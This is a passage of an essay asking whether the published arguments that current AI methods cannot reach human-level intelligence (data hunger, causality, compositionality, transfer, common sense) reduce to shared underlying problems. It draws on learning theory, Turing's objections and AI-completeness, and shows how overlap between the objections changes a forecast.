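# Whether the arguments that current AI methods cannot reach human-level intelligence share a few common problems

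## The published objections and what they claim

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that performs about as well as people at the full range of tasks people do. Researchers have argued since the 1950s over whether the methods of the day could lead to it. Critics have objected that the methods need too much data, do not capture cause and effect, and cannot recombine what they have learned, among many other reasons. The research group AI Impacts (2019) collected eleven of these arguments in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, and remarked that some of them might be special instances of more general challenges. If so, the list gives less reason for pessimism, because a single advance might solve several problems that would otherwise each need their own solution.

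### How the systems learn

Most of the objections concern neural networks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a simple account of how they work in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018). An artificial neuron multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, often with the function f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A network consists of layers of these neurons, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. In an image classifier, the first layer receives data from the picture, and each neuron in the last layer stands for a label such as "cat" or "car".

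To train the network, a program shows it a labeled picture, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the "cat" neuron outputs 0.2 for a picture of a cat, when the right answer is 1. The slope of f there is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the program uses it to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the output. Back-propagation carries this calculation backward through the earlier layers. Gradient descent is the repetition of these small adjustments, and the objective function is the measure of error they reduce. Brooks says training usually takes millions of pictures.

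Deep learning, which means training networks with many layers, produces a mapping from inputs to outputs. In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) argues that this mapping handles new inputs well when it can interpolate between known examples, but badly when it must extrapolate beyond them.

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the input and runs the network again. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in existing text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answer, so pretraining can use enormous quantities of it. The computer scientist Jérémie Sublime (2024) reports in *The AI Race* that OpenAI's GPT-3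 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

Reinforcement learning adds a different teaching signal, a score for each attempt the system makes. The training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Nobody needs to know the best answer in advance, only how to score an attempt. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, by playing against itself with no human games to copy. Chatbot developers used ratings of replies, from people and from other AI systems, as the score. Later they added tasks that a program can check, such as mathematical proofs or code that has to pass tests.

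### What "human-level" and "current methods" mean

Writers on the subject set different standards for human-level intelligence. AI Impacts uses the one from its 2016 survey of AI experts: unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets a lower standard, a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and has a separate term for one that outdoes the most intelligent human. Sublime's standard is the highest. By "artificial general intelligence" he means an agent that would far surpass the brightest people. A critic could therefore be right that current methods cannot meet Sublime's standard but wrong that they cannot meet Chalmers's. AI Impacts and Chalmers both judge a system by what it does, regardless of what may be going on inside it.

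"Current methods" is the vaguer phrase. AI Impacts uses it for techniques that engineers already know, involving no "qualitatively new ideas", and concedes that it has not defined the phrase precisely. The methods it covers also change over time. At the end of 2017, Marcus described deep learning, as people mostly used it, as "essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns", and his examples were image classifiers and programs that play Atari games or pick an answer out of a paragraph. Sublime, writing in 2023, was considering GPT-4. Critics in 2018 and 2019 could not examine systems like the leading ones of late 2026, which combined large-scale pretraining with long written reasoning before an answer, the use of tools such as search engines and code, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

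Whether a 2019 objection covers the systems of 2026 depends on what counts as a new idea. The later systems combine back-propagation, language models and reinforcement learning, all of which were familiar in 2019. If combining them doesn't count as a new idea, the later systems are extensions of 2019 methods, and what they achieve is evidence about the 2019 objections. If it does count, an objection could have been true of the methods it targeted without applying to anything built since. Marcus allowed for this by including the words "thus far" in nine of the ten section headings that state his concerns. Sublime instead extended the argument to most future systems, arguing that deep learning would very likely stay dominant for decades.

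### The eleven arguments of 2019

AI Impacts divides its list into "inside view" arguments, which look at how current methods work, and "outside view" arguments, which reason from how similar cases turned out. The inside-view group begins with knowledge and data:

- *Innate knowledge.* Intelligence relies on prior knowledge that nobody can at present instil by training, recreate by artificial evolution or write in by hand; the source is Marcus.
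- *Data hunger.* Training a system to human level with current methods will take more data than people can generate or acquire, again from Marcus.

Six more arguments each name a capacity that human-level intelligence requires and that current methods cannot produce, or can produce only with great difficulty:

- *Causal models.* The missing capacity is building rich, flexible and explanatory models of what causes what, according to Brenden Lake and colleagues (2016), Marcus, and Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*.
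- *Compositionality.* Here it is exploiting the systematic ways in which meanings combine, in language and in thought, for which AI Impacts cites Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), and Lake and Marco Baroni (2017).
- *Symbolic rules.* Marcus holds that current methods extract statistical patterns where intelligence needs abstract rules.
- *Hierarchical structure.* Marcus also holds that they have no good way to handle things built out of nested parts, such as a sentence with a clause inside a clause.
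- *Transfer learning.* Lessons from one task should carry over to tasks that are similar or that differ in systematic ways, and Marcus and Lake and colleagues find this lacking.
- *Common sense.* Understanding language and reasoning about new situations both take everyday knowledge, as argued by Marcus and Ernest Davis (2015) and by Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*.

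The outside-view arguments are about track records:

- *Lack of progress.* Researchers set themselves tasks decades ago, such as manipulating objects with a robot arm and answering open-ended questions, and still have not solved them, as Brooks and Michael Jordan both observed in 2018.
- *Past predictions.* Earlier researchers expected the methods of their own time to reach human level and were wrong, a history that Chalmers recounts.
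- *Other fields.* Some fields took centuries or longer to crack, and Brooks suspects that AI is one of them.

AI Impacts points out that a reader can dispute any of the six capacity arguments by denying either that the capacity is necessary or that current methods cannot produce it.

The AI Impacts compilers started from criticisms they already knew, searched for more and asked colleagues for suggestions. They included an argument if it sounded plausible to them or if they believed other researchers took it seriously, and took no position on how strong any argument was. They also cited works that support pessimism, whether or not the author is a pessimist. The clearest case is Chalmers, who writes in the passage they quote that failed predictions should temper optimism, but in the same paper puts the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

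AI Impacts deliberately left two kinds of argument off its list. One kind, for which it names the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, holds that a machine could match human performance and still lack something inside, such as consciousness or real understanding. These arguments don't bear on the list, which concerns performance. The other kind only undercuts the case for optimism, for example by arguing that people have overstated recent progress in machine learning, without giving a reason to expect failure.

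AI Impacts addresses overlap only in its remark about more general challenges, and doesn't specify which items it had in mind. Its footnotes offer one small hint, as the entries for innate knowledge and data hunger both cite the section of a paper in which Marcus complains that deep learning is data hungry. Marcus argues for innateness more directly in a companion paper, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which lists ten things that designers might build into a machine from the start. The list includes causality and structured, algebraic representations, so the innate-knowledge argument already contains parts of what AI Impacts treats as separate capacities.

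Two of the cited authors had themselves named a general challenge. Marcus ends his list of ten concerns by saying that many of them (the need for large amounts of data, vulnerability to being fooled, trouble with open-ended inference and with transfer) are extensions of one fundamental problem, generalising beyond the space of training examples. Pearl treats transfer learning, lifelong learning and explainable AI as subtasks of a general problem of robustness, and holds that solving it requires a causal model of the environment. These are rival accounts of the underlying problem, and both include transfer.

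### The same complaints under other names

The table sets the AI Impacts list beside Marcus's ten concerns, with Marcus's own numbering, and beside the limits that Sublime describes.

| AI Impacts | Marcus | Sublime |
|---|---|---|
| Innate knowledge | 6. Poor integration with prior knowledge | – |
| Data hunger | 1. Data hungry | Volume of training data |
| Causal models | 7. Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | – |
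| Compositionality | Discussed under 3 | – |
| Symbolic rules | Part of the proposed remedy | No symbolic learning |
| Hierarchical structure | 3. No natural way to handle hierarchy | No handling of complex structured data |
| Transfer learning | 2. Shallow, with limited transfer | Narrow range of tasks |
| Common sense | 4. Struggles with open-ended inference; also part of 6 | Common sense an illusion produced by brute-force learning |
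| – | 5. Not transparent | Black-box answers, treated as a danger in use |
| – | 8. Presumes a largely stable world | – |
| – | 9. Answers not fully trustworthy | Confident false answers |
| – | 10. Difficult to engineer with | – |
| – | – | Fixed inputs and outputs |
| – | – | Need for a differentiable objective |
| – | – | Diminishing returns from repeated training |
| Three track-record arguments | – | – |

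The close match between the first two columns is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because both lists largely reflect Marcus's views. He is an author of at least one source for each of the eight inside-view arguments, and the only author AI Impacts cites for four of them (innate knowledge, data hunger, symbolic rules and hierarchical structure).

Marcus's remaining four concerns are more about reliability than missing abilities. Networks had mistaken yellow and black stripes for school buses and 3D-printed turtles for rifles. Marcus also warns that systems can fail when the world changes, and cites Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches. It did well at first but missed the peak of the 2013 season. He presents the ninth concern as partly a consequence of the others and the tenth as following from the previous nine, so even by his own account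 the ten are not independent.

Sublime adds objections about how networks are trained. A network has fixed input and output layers, and according to Sublime, changing either means training again from scratch. Gradient descent needs an objective function whose slope the training program can compute, and such a function is hard to write for many tasks, such as rating a conversational reply when nobody knows the best one. In the argument about diminishing returns, Sublime defines a quantity L, which measures how well a trained system handles problems beyond its examples. L depends on the complexity of the problem and of the model, and on the number of examples relative to each. Sublime posits that for a fixed design and problem, L falls to zero as examples accumulate, and infers that repeated rounds of self-training must level off before they produce an intelligence explosion.

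Some of these are familiar objections under different names. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, at first played only one of the game's three factions and only on maps it knew, and could not adapt to the others. Sublime reports this as a limit on adaptability, while AI Impacts would classify it as a problem of transfer.

### Which complaints are old

Many of the objections predate deep learning. J.-M. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, finds waves of philosophical criticism peaking around 1958, 1988 and 2018, each following a run of early successes. In the first wave, Frank Rosenblatt had promised that the perceptron, an early neural network, would lead to machines that could form concepts and translate languages, and the program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. The philosopher Hubert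 Dreyfus replied that such programs could not tell essential features from inessential ones or take account of context. In the second wave, Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized a new generation of neural networks over compositionality, and Dreyfus, writing with his brother Stuart, raised the problem of common-sense knowledge.

Chauvet then traces several of Marcus's ten concerns to earlier debates. The concern about hierarchical structure goes back to the 1988 dispute over whether thought has the structure of a language. The one about open-ended inference continues the questioning of Hector Levesque, who asked in 1988 how people can tell at once whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. The worry about transparency repeats an older one about whether the inner units of a network mean anything. Chauvet finds only the demand for an explicit grasp of cause and effect to be new, and he hedges even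 that, since defenders of symbolic AI (programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules) had argued in the previous round of the debate that rules could capture causal inferences.

Three peaks are weak evidence of a cycle, and their dates are imprecise. The book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert that Chauvet credits with killing off the perceptron came out in 1969, eleven years after the first supposed peak. There is better evidence that particular complaints recur, because anyone can compare the texts. The comparison also shows that in 1988 the common-sense objection applied to symbolic programs as much as to neural networks, which the later lists obscure. The objection therefore cannot be purely about learning from data.

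By 2018, critics seldom made the older objection that artificial neurons were unlike real ones, and Chauvet reports that hardly anyone still appealed to a lack of computing power. The argument about computing power soon came back in another form. In *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon* (2020), Asya Bergal, who had worked on the AI Impacts list, gave a possible shortage of computing power as a reason for doubt separate from any defect in the methods.

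Other objections gained prominence as language models spread, and interviews with experts later identified about forty limitations. One is the lack of a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to actions. Sublime cites this as a reason some researchers doubt that language models reason at all. Another is weakness at planning long tasks. A third is the lack of continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills during use and keep them without losing old ones. AI Impacts had no entry for it in 2019. Sublime has a similar requirement, that a general intelligence remember the problems and solutions it has met so that it does not repeat mistakes.

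## When one objection is a special case of another

Marcus and Pearl each proposed a single problem that would explain several of these objections. Testing such a proposal requires knowing exactly how the problems are supposed to be connected. Two problems can have the same cause or the same solution without one being a special case of the other, and the difference affects how much work remains after one is solved.

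### Five relations between two problems

One problem is a special case of another if any solution to the second must also solve the first. For example, when an image classifier trained on daytime photographs fails at night, the failure is a special case of the problem of distribution shift, where the situations a system meets in use differ from those it was trained on. A classifier that handled every such shift would also handle photographs taken at night.

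A single system or person that has solved problem B but still has problem A refutes the claim that A is a special case of B. People with severe amnesia can reason and hold a conversation but cannot form lasting new memories, so the lack of continual learning is not a special case of an inability to reason. Failing to find a counterexample proves less, because it may only mean that nobody has built the right system yet.

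Asking the question in both directions separates special cases from the other relations.

| Relation | Example | Could a system solve B but not A? | Could a system solve A but not B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is a special case of B | A: failing at night. B: failing under distribution shift | No | Yes |
| Solving B is a prerequisite for solving A | A: fetching an egg from an untidy kitchen. B: telling eggs from other objects | Yes | No |
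| A and B have a common cause | A: miscounting the letters in a word. B: misspelling it backward | Yes | Yes |
| One remedy fixes both | A: out-of-date facts. B: misremembered quotations | Yes | Yes |
| A and B rest on the same evidence | A: lack of innate knowledge. B: data hunger | Yes | Yes |

If problem A is a special case of problem B, solving B also solves A. If B is only a prerequisite for A, solving B can leave A unsolved. For example, a robot that can tell an egg from a lemon may still grip the egg too hard and crush it. The two relationships are easy to confuse because in both cases engineers would do well to start with B.

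The answers to both questions are the same for the other three relations, so we need a further question to tell them apart. To identify a common cause, we can ask what happens when the cause is removed. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and passes them to the network as the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network receives three numbers instead of eleven letters, which could explain trouble with both counting letters and spelling. Memorizing letter counts would fix only the counting. Feeding in one letter at a time would remove this cause of both errors, although a network that counts badly might still get the total wrong.

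Two problems can have the same remedy even though their causes are different. A language model's facts go out of date because its training ended on a certain day, and it garbles quotations because it has not stored the exact words. Giving the model a search engine can correct both problems. Retraining it on this year's news would update the facts but would not fix the quotations.

Two objections are most weakly related when they only share evidence. AI Impacts cites the same section of Marcus's paper for the objection that current methods lack innate knowledge and the objection that they need too much data. A mistake in that section would weaken both objections without solving either problem. Unlimited data would solve the second problem, but the system would still have no innate knowledge.

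Nobandegani, Campoli and Shultz (2018), in *Bringing Order to the Cognitive Fallacy Zoo*, similarly distinguished special cases from causes when they tried to organize the long list of known errors in human reasoning. One of these errors is the decoy effect, in which people choosing between two options change their preference when a third appears, even though it is worse than one of the originals in every respect. Nobody should pick the third option, so the choice is really the same as before. The decoy effect is therefore a special case of the framing effect, which covers any case in which people respond differently to equivalent tasks.

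Their example of a cause is base-rate neglect, which is ignoring how common something was to begin with. It can produce the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment, people read a description d of Linda, who is bright, outspoken and politically active, and judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Write T for "bank teller" and F for "feminist". The correct comparison is

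P(F and T | d) / P(T | d) = [P(d | F and T) / P(d | T)] × [P(F and T) / P(T)]

Suppose the description fits feminist bank tellers four times as often as it fits bank tellers in general, and one bank teller in five is a feminist. The ratio is then 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is below 1, as it must be. Someone who neglects base rates leaves out the 0.2, gets 4, and commits the conjunction fallacy.

Nobandegani and colleagues conclude that the two relations require different research strategies. A complete account of a general problem has to cover all its special cases, so it is harder to give than an account of any one of them. An account of a cause also explains its effect, so they recommend working on the first link in a causal chain. But they also show that availability bias, the habit of overestimating the probability of extreme events, can also produce the conjunction fallacy, provided people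 find the combined event much more extreme than its parts. Correcting base-rate neglect might therefore leave many conjunction errors. Likewise, removing one cause of an AI system's failure solves the problem only if there is no other cause.

### The two premises of a capability objection

Each of the six capacity arguments on the AI Impacts list has two premises:

1. Human-level AI needs X.
2. Current methods cannot produce X.

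Two objections that look alike may overlap in only one of these premises.

Suppose two critics agree that current methods cannot learn from a handful of examples. The first thinks human-level AI needs this ability because some diseases have only a handful of recorded cases. The second thinks it needs the ability because a new employee has to learn a firm's habits within days. A system that diagnosed rare diseases by reasoning from medical textbooks would show that the first critic was wrong about what the task required, but it would not answer the second critic's objection.

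Two objections can also share their first premise. Two critics might agree that human-level intelligence requires common sense but disagree about why current methods can't produce it. One blames the training text, because people seldom write down what is obvious, and the other blames the lack of explicit symbols inside the network. Training on video might answer the first objection but would not answer the second.

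Evidence for the second premise usually comes from tests that AI systems fail, and Keller and Eisenmann warn against concluding too much from these failures. They think many critics assume that a machine either has a mental capacity at the human level or lacks it altogether, and so take any gap in performance as proof that the machine lacks it. Their main example is theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what that person thinks is inside. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, often answered as if the person believed the label, and Ullman concluded that language models probably have no theory of mind.

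Later work by Pi and colleagues, which Keller and Eisenmann report, traced many of these errors to language models' trouble inferring that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. Many of the errors went away when the researchers spelled this out. Much of the failure was therefore due to poor knowledge of the physical world, although the test had seemed to support an objection about other minds. Other tests showed a partial ability, and on one set of tasks written from scratch, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people.

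Passing a test can mislead too. GPT-4 did as well as people on established false-belief tasks, but its training data probably included them.

If a capacity comes in degrees, both premises have to refer to the same degree of it. Human-level AI may well need some grasp of what other people believe, and current methods may well not produce a perfect one, but it doesn't follow that current methods can't reach human-level AI. The objection works only if current methods must fall short of the degree that human-level AI needs, and a failed test rarely shows that by itself.

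### Turing's attempt to merge objections

The idea that some objections are disguised forms of others goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper proposes replacing the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. It also answers nine objections, which appeal to the soul, the feared consequences of thinking machines, the limits of formal logic, consciousness, various things machines supposedly cannot do, their supposed inability to originate anything, the continuity of the nervous system, the absence of rules for human behavior, and extrasensory perception.

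The capability objections descend directly from the "arguments from various disabilities." In these arguments, people grant that machines can do many things but insist that no machine will ever do X, where X might be learning from experience, using words properly, having a sense of humor, falling in love or enjoying strawberries and cream. Turing thought that people mostly based these claims on the machines they had seen, which were ugly, did one job and varied little in their behavior. The claims therefore shared the same evidence, which was poor evidence about machines with far more storage.

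Turing also proposed a closer connection between two objections, writing that the complaint that machines lack diversity of behavior is "just a way of saying" that they lack storage capacity. The counterexample test counts against this claim. Turing guessed that 10^9 binary digits, about 125 megabytes, would be enough to play the imitation game well. Home computers passed that figure in the 1990s but still could not hold a conversation. Storage was at most a prerequisite for varied behavior, and most of the problem remained once computers had enough of it.

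Turing's best-known reduction holds that the disability arguments, which claim that a machine could never do some task X, are often "disguised forms of the argument from consciousness". He observes that critics are seldom impressed by a description of how a machine could do X, because any mechanical method seems to them too lowly to count. A good test for a disguised objection is therefore whether the critic would still object if the machine did X. If so, the objection isn't about performance, and it belongs with the arguments about inner experience that AI Impacts left off its list.

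Turing applied the same test to Ada Lovelace's objection. She had written in the nineteenth century that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned computer, could only do what people knew how to order it to do. One version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often did. He expected the critic to answer that the surprise came from a creative act in Turing's own mind, which is again an argument about consciousness.

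Not everyone accepts this reduction. According to *The Turing Test*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bringsjord and colleagues argued in 2001 that Turing relied on a superficial idea of surprise. A program can surprise its author merely because the author was careless, without originating anything. If they are right, originality is a separate objection, and it concerns performance, since people originate new sentences whenever they talk. The entry also questions the necessity premise for some of the disabilities. An intelligent alien might not like strawberries, and it seems parochial to hold that against it.

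### "AI-complete" problems

Computer scientists use reductions to show more exactly that one problem contains another. A reduction from problem P to problem Q is a procedure that turns every instance of P into an instance of Q, so that anyone who can solve Q can also solve P. Some reductions are unexpected, such as the one that turns the question of whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once into a question about coloring a different network with three colors.

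NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm could solve every other problem in NP by using a solver for that problem as a subroutine. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how thousands of problems from physics, biology, industry and logic turned out to be the same problem as far as polynomial-time computation is concerned, so either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none do.

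Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, explained in 1991 that solving an AI-complete problem requires building human-level intelligence. Its examples were seeing and using language as well as a person does. Every attempt at these problems had run into difficulty because of the amount of background knowledge they seemed to need, even though both looked like self-contained projects.

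Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), tried to turn the slang into a theory. The starting point is a "Human Oracle", an imaginary function that takes in a string of text and can compute whatever any human mind can compute. The definitions follow those for NP:

- A problem is *AI-complete* if the Human Oracle can solve it and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any other problem the Oracle can solve into it.
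- A problem is *AI-hard* if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time. The Oracle need not be able to solve it.
- A problem is *AI-easy* if a computer could solve it in polynomial time by consulting an oracle for some AI problem.

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test. Any question that people can answer could come up in the test, so a machine that always passes can answer them all. Question answering is the second, because a question-answering program could treat each remark in a Turing test as a question and return the answer as its reply. Speech understanding is the third, since ordinary text-to-speech software can turn written questions into spoken ones. Programming is AI-hard, because one possible assignment is to write a program that replies to a given remark as a person would. Chess doesn't qualify, because a chess position can't encode an arbitrary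 question.

These proofs are much weaker than the NP-completeness proofs they are modeled on, because NP has an exact mathematical definition and nobody can write down the set of problems that human minds can solve. An earlier definition, by Luis von Ahn and colleagues in 2003, counted a problem as hard if no current program solved it and the AI community agreed that it was hard, which Yampolskiy describes as democratic consensus. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) included a human in the model of computation and classified problems partly by how much of the work the human had to do. In practice, people mostly use "AI-complete" to convey how difficult a problem is, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on the term.

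*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) raises the same difficulty with a later attempted proof, which treated the range of situations and responses in human life as if it were a mathematical object. Nobody can prove a reduction to a problem that depends on that range without defining it rigorously, though it might be possible to test a reduction by experiment.

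Yampolskiy's list of probable AI-complete problems includes machine translation and working out which sense of a word a writer intends. Language models now do both well, yet critics still list things these models cannot do. So either those tasks were not AI-complete, or the models do them less completely than the definition requires. The people who proposed the term were right that the tasks had something in common, since training on large amounts of text improved translation, word-sense identification and question answering together. But one training method can improve several tasks even if none of them includes the others.

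### What overlap does to a forecast

How objections overlap matters a great deal for forecasting AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives each of the eight inside-view objections a 20% chance of being decisive, meaning that it would be enough by itself to keep current methods from reaching human level. If the objections are independent, the chance that none of them is decisive is 0.8^8, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one is decisive is about 83%. In that case, the forecaster should be pessimistic about current methods even if they find every objection rather unconvincing.

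Suppose the eight objections reduce to three independent problems, each with a 20% chance of being decisive. The chance that at least one is decisive falls to 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%. If all eight reduce to a single problem, the chance is 20%. The forecast has changed from probable failure to probable success, even though the forecaster's view of each objection is the same.

Partial overlap gives figures in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a common cause makes all eight objections decisive at once, and that otherwise each independently has a one-in-nine chance of being decisive. Each objection then still has a 20% chance overall of being decisive, and the chance that at least one is decisive is 65%.

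Shared evidence has a similar effect on the forecast, even when the problems are separate. If there is an even chance that the evidence behind all eight problems is worthless, and each has a 40% chance of being decisive if the evidence is sound, the chance that at least one is decisive is again 49%. This is less reassuring to an engineer than to a forecaster, because if the evidence is sound, there are still eight problems to solve.

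Overlap can also raise the chance that at least one objection is decisive above 83%. This can happen when solving one problem makes another worse, because the objections are then less likely to fail together.

### When a general challenge explains something

Just giving the eight objections a collective name does not justify lowering the probability from 83% to 20%. They are all, in a sense, special cases of current systems being "not intelligent enough", but if that phrase only means that at least one of the eight problems remains, its chance of being decisive is still 83%. A general challenge is also at least as likely to be decisive as its likeliest special case. If one of the eight had a 35% chance of being decisive, the problem behind them all would have at least a 35% chance too.

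No experiment could disprove the diagnosis "not intelligent enough" either, because it applies to any system that fails at a task requiring intelligence. The framing effect has a similar but milder problem. Its definition covers any difference in how people respond to equivalent tasks, so other errors are easy to classify as framing effects, but doing so reveals little about why people make them.

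A reduction can also be empty because the conversion itself solves the problem. Aaronson gives the example of using a waterfall to play chess. In principle, one could encode a chess position in the motion of the water at the top and read off a good move at the bottom. But working out the code would almost certainly mean solving the chess problem first, so the waterfall would contribute nothing. Complexity theorists guard against this by requiring the conversion to use less computing power than solving the problem would. Reducing common sense to search, on the grounds that a system can always look up the fact it needs, would have a similar flaw, because knowing which of millions of facts matters is a large part of common sense.

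A general challenge is useful if a researcher can describe it without listing the objections it is supposed to explain, and if a system could overcome it while still having other faults. The objections under it should also weaken together as systems make progress on it. Marcus proposes that many of the problems come from a failure to generalise beyond the training examples. This can be tested, because a system that generalised well but still needed as much data as current systems would count against it. The proposal doesn't cover every objection on the list, since a system could generalise well and still forget everything it did last week.

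## Data hunger, innate knowledge and transfer

Data hunger, the lack of innate knowledge and poor transfer are three separate objections on the AI Impacts list, but they may all describe a learner that knows too little when it starts a task. Such a learner needs many examples. It can start with more knowledge if a designer builds it in, or if it learned something useful on an earlier task. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves how many examples a learner needs, defines exactly how much a learner still has to find out when it starts.

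### How many examples are enough

Suppose a doctor wants to find out which of 100 common ingredients a patient is allergic to. The patient keeps a diary of meals, and any meal that contains an allergen causes a reaction. The answer could be any subset of the 100 ingredients, so there are 2^100 possible answers, or hypotheses. A hypothesis that fits the whole diary could still be wrong, but the longer the diary, the less likely it is to be badly wrong.

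*Lecture 24* (2025), a set of university course notes, proves the standard result on how long the diary must be. The doctor can rely on any hypothesis that fits all m entries if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

H is the set of hypotheses the doctor is considering, |H| is the number of hypotheses in it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The error rate of a hypothesis is the chance that it is wrong about the next meal, and ε is the highest error rate the doctor will accept. A hypothesis with a higher error rate could still fit every diary entry by chance, and δ is the acceptable risk of that happening. The result assumes that H contains the right answer, and that past and future meals are independent random draws from the same distribution.

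The proof starts with a hypothesis whose error rate is above ε. It fits one random entry with probability less than 1 − ε, and all m entries with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits the whole diary is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

With ε and δ both at 0.05, a doctor who considers all 2^100 hypotheses needs about 20 × (69.31 + 3.00) = 1,446 meals. A doctor who already knows that only 20 of the ingredients ever cause allergies has 2^20 hypotheses and needs about 20 × (13.86 + 3.00) = 337 meals, which is 1,109 fewer. Each halving of the number of hypotheses saves about 14 meals, whether the doctor learned the relevant fact in medical school, worked it out from earlier patients or was born knowing it. This is the best argument for treating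 the three objections as one.

Prior knowledge usually makes some hypotheses less plausible without ruling them out. We can represent this by giving every hypothesis h a weight p(h) before seeing any data, with the weights adding up to 1. If the learner picks the highest-weighted hypothesis that fits the data, nearly the same proof works with ln(1/p(h*)) in place of ln|H|, where h* is the correct hypothesis. The three objections might then share the quantity ln(1/p(h*)), which is small when the correct hypothesis starts with a high weight.

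The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, which can be far more than the learner needs. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights uses 16 bits, there are 2^(2.8 trillion) possible networks, and the unweighted bound is about 39 trillion examples, some 130 times the number of tokens in GPT-3's training data. The comparison is rough, because predicting text is not a yes-or-no question with a perfect answer. But GPT-3 learned to handle new text, so its design and training method must have favored some of those networks heavily over others. In this sense, current methods already contain a good deal of prior knowledge that nobody wrote down.

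### Why every learner needs some prior knowledge

Because the weights add up to 1, a learner that favors one hypothesis has to disfavor others. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner can avoid this choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from the mornings before, whether it will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction strategies. Each strategy makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every strategy is wrong half the time, no better than tossing a coin.

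Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree with researchers who have concluded that all learning algorithms are equally good, because the average treats all eight histories as equally likely. That amounts to assuming that each morning has nothing to do with the ones before, which would leave nothing to learn. They conclude only that no algorithm can learn well in every possible world from data alone, so each one must have an inductive bias, a tendency to favor some answers over others that fit the data equally well.

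Another version of the theorem does not depend on averaging. For any algorithm that learns to answer yes-or-no questions from fewer than half of the possible inputs, there is a task that some other algorithm would solve perfectly, but on which this one has at least a one-in-seven chance of getting at least an eighth of cases wrong. This is because the answers it was trained on need not be related to the answers for other inputs. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of this version, which comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014).

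The textbook also has an example from animal learning. Rats readily learn to avoid food that makes them sick. But if an electric shock repeatedly follows a certain food, they keep eating it, and they don't learn to connect a sound with nausea. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest that rats have built-in knowledge about what food can do. This knowledge presumably saves them from being poisoned repeatedly while they consider irrelevant explanations, but makes a few true lessons very hard to learn.

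The theorems support half of Marcus's argument for innateness. They show that a learner needs some prior knowledge, but not that this knowledge has to resemble what babies are born with or that a person has to write it in. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses assumptions about the problem. The mathematics allows that model to come from earlier learning.

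### Learning the prior from other tasks

Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) works out when this is possible. The learner is given related tasks, such as recognizing different people's faces, drawn at random from what Baxter calls an environment. It receives m examples of each of n tasks and looks among many sets of hypotheses for one that contains a good hypothesis for each task. When a new task arrives, it considers only the hypotheses in that set.

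The doctor's problem shows how this saves data. This time the doctor knows that only 20 of the 100 ingredients can cause allergies, but not which 20, and has n patients who each keep a diary of m meals. There are about 5.4 × 10^20 possible lists of 20 ingredients, and for each list there are 2^20 possible sets of allergies per patient. If we apply the earlier proof to the error rate averaged over all the patients, we get

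m ≥ (1/ε)(20 ln 2 + (ln(5.4 × 10^20) + ln(1/δ))/n)

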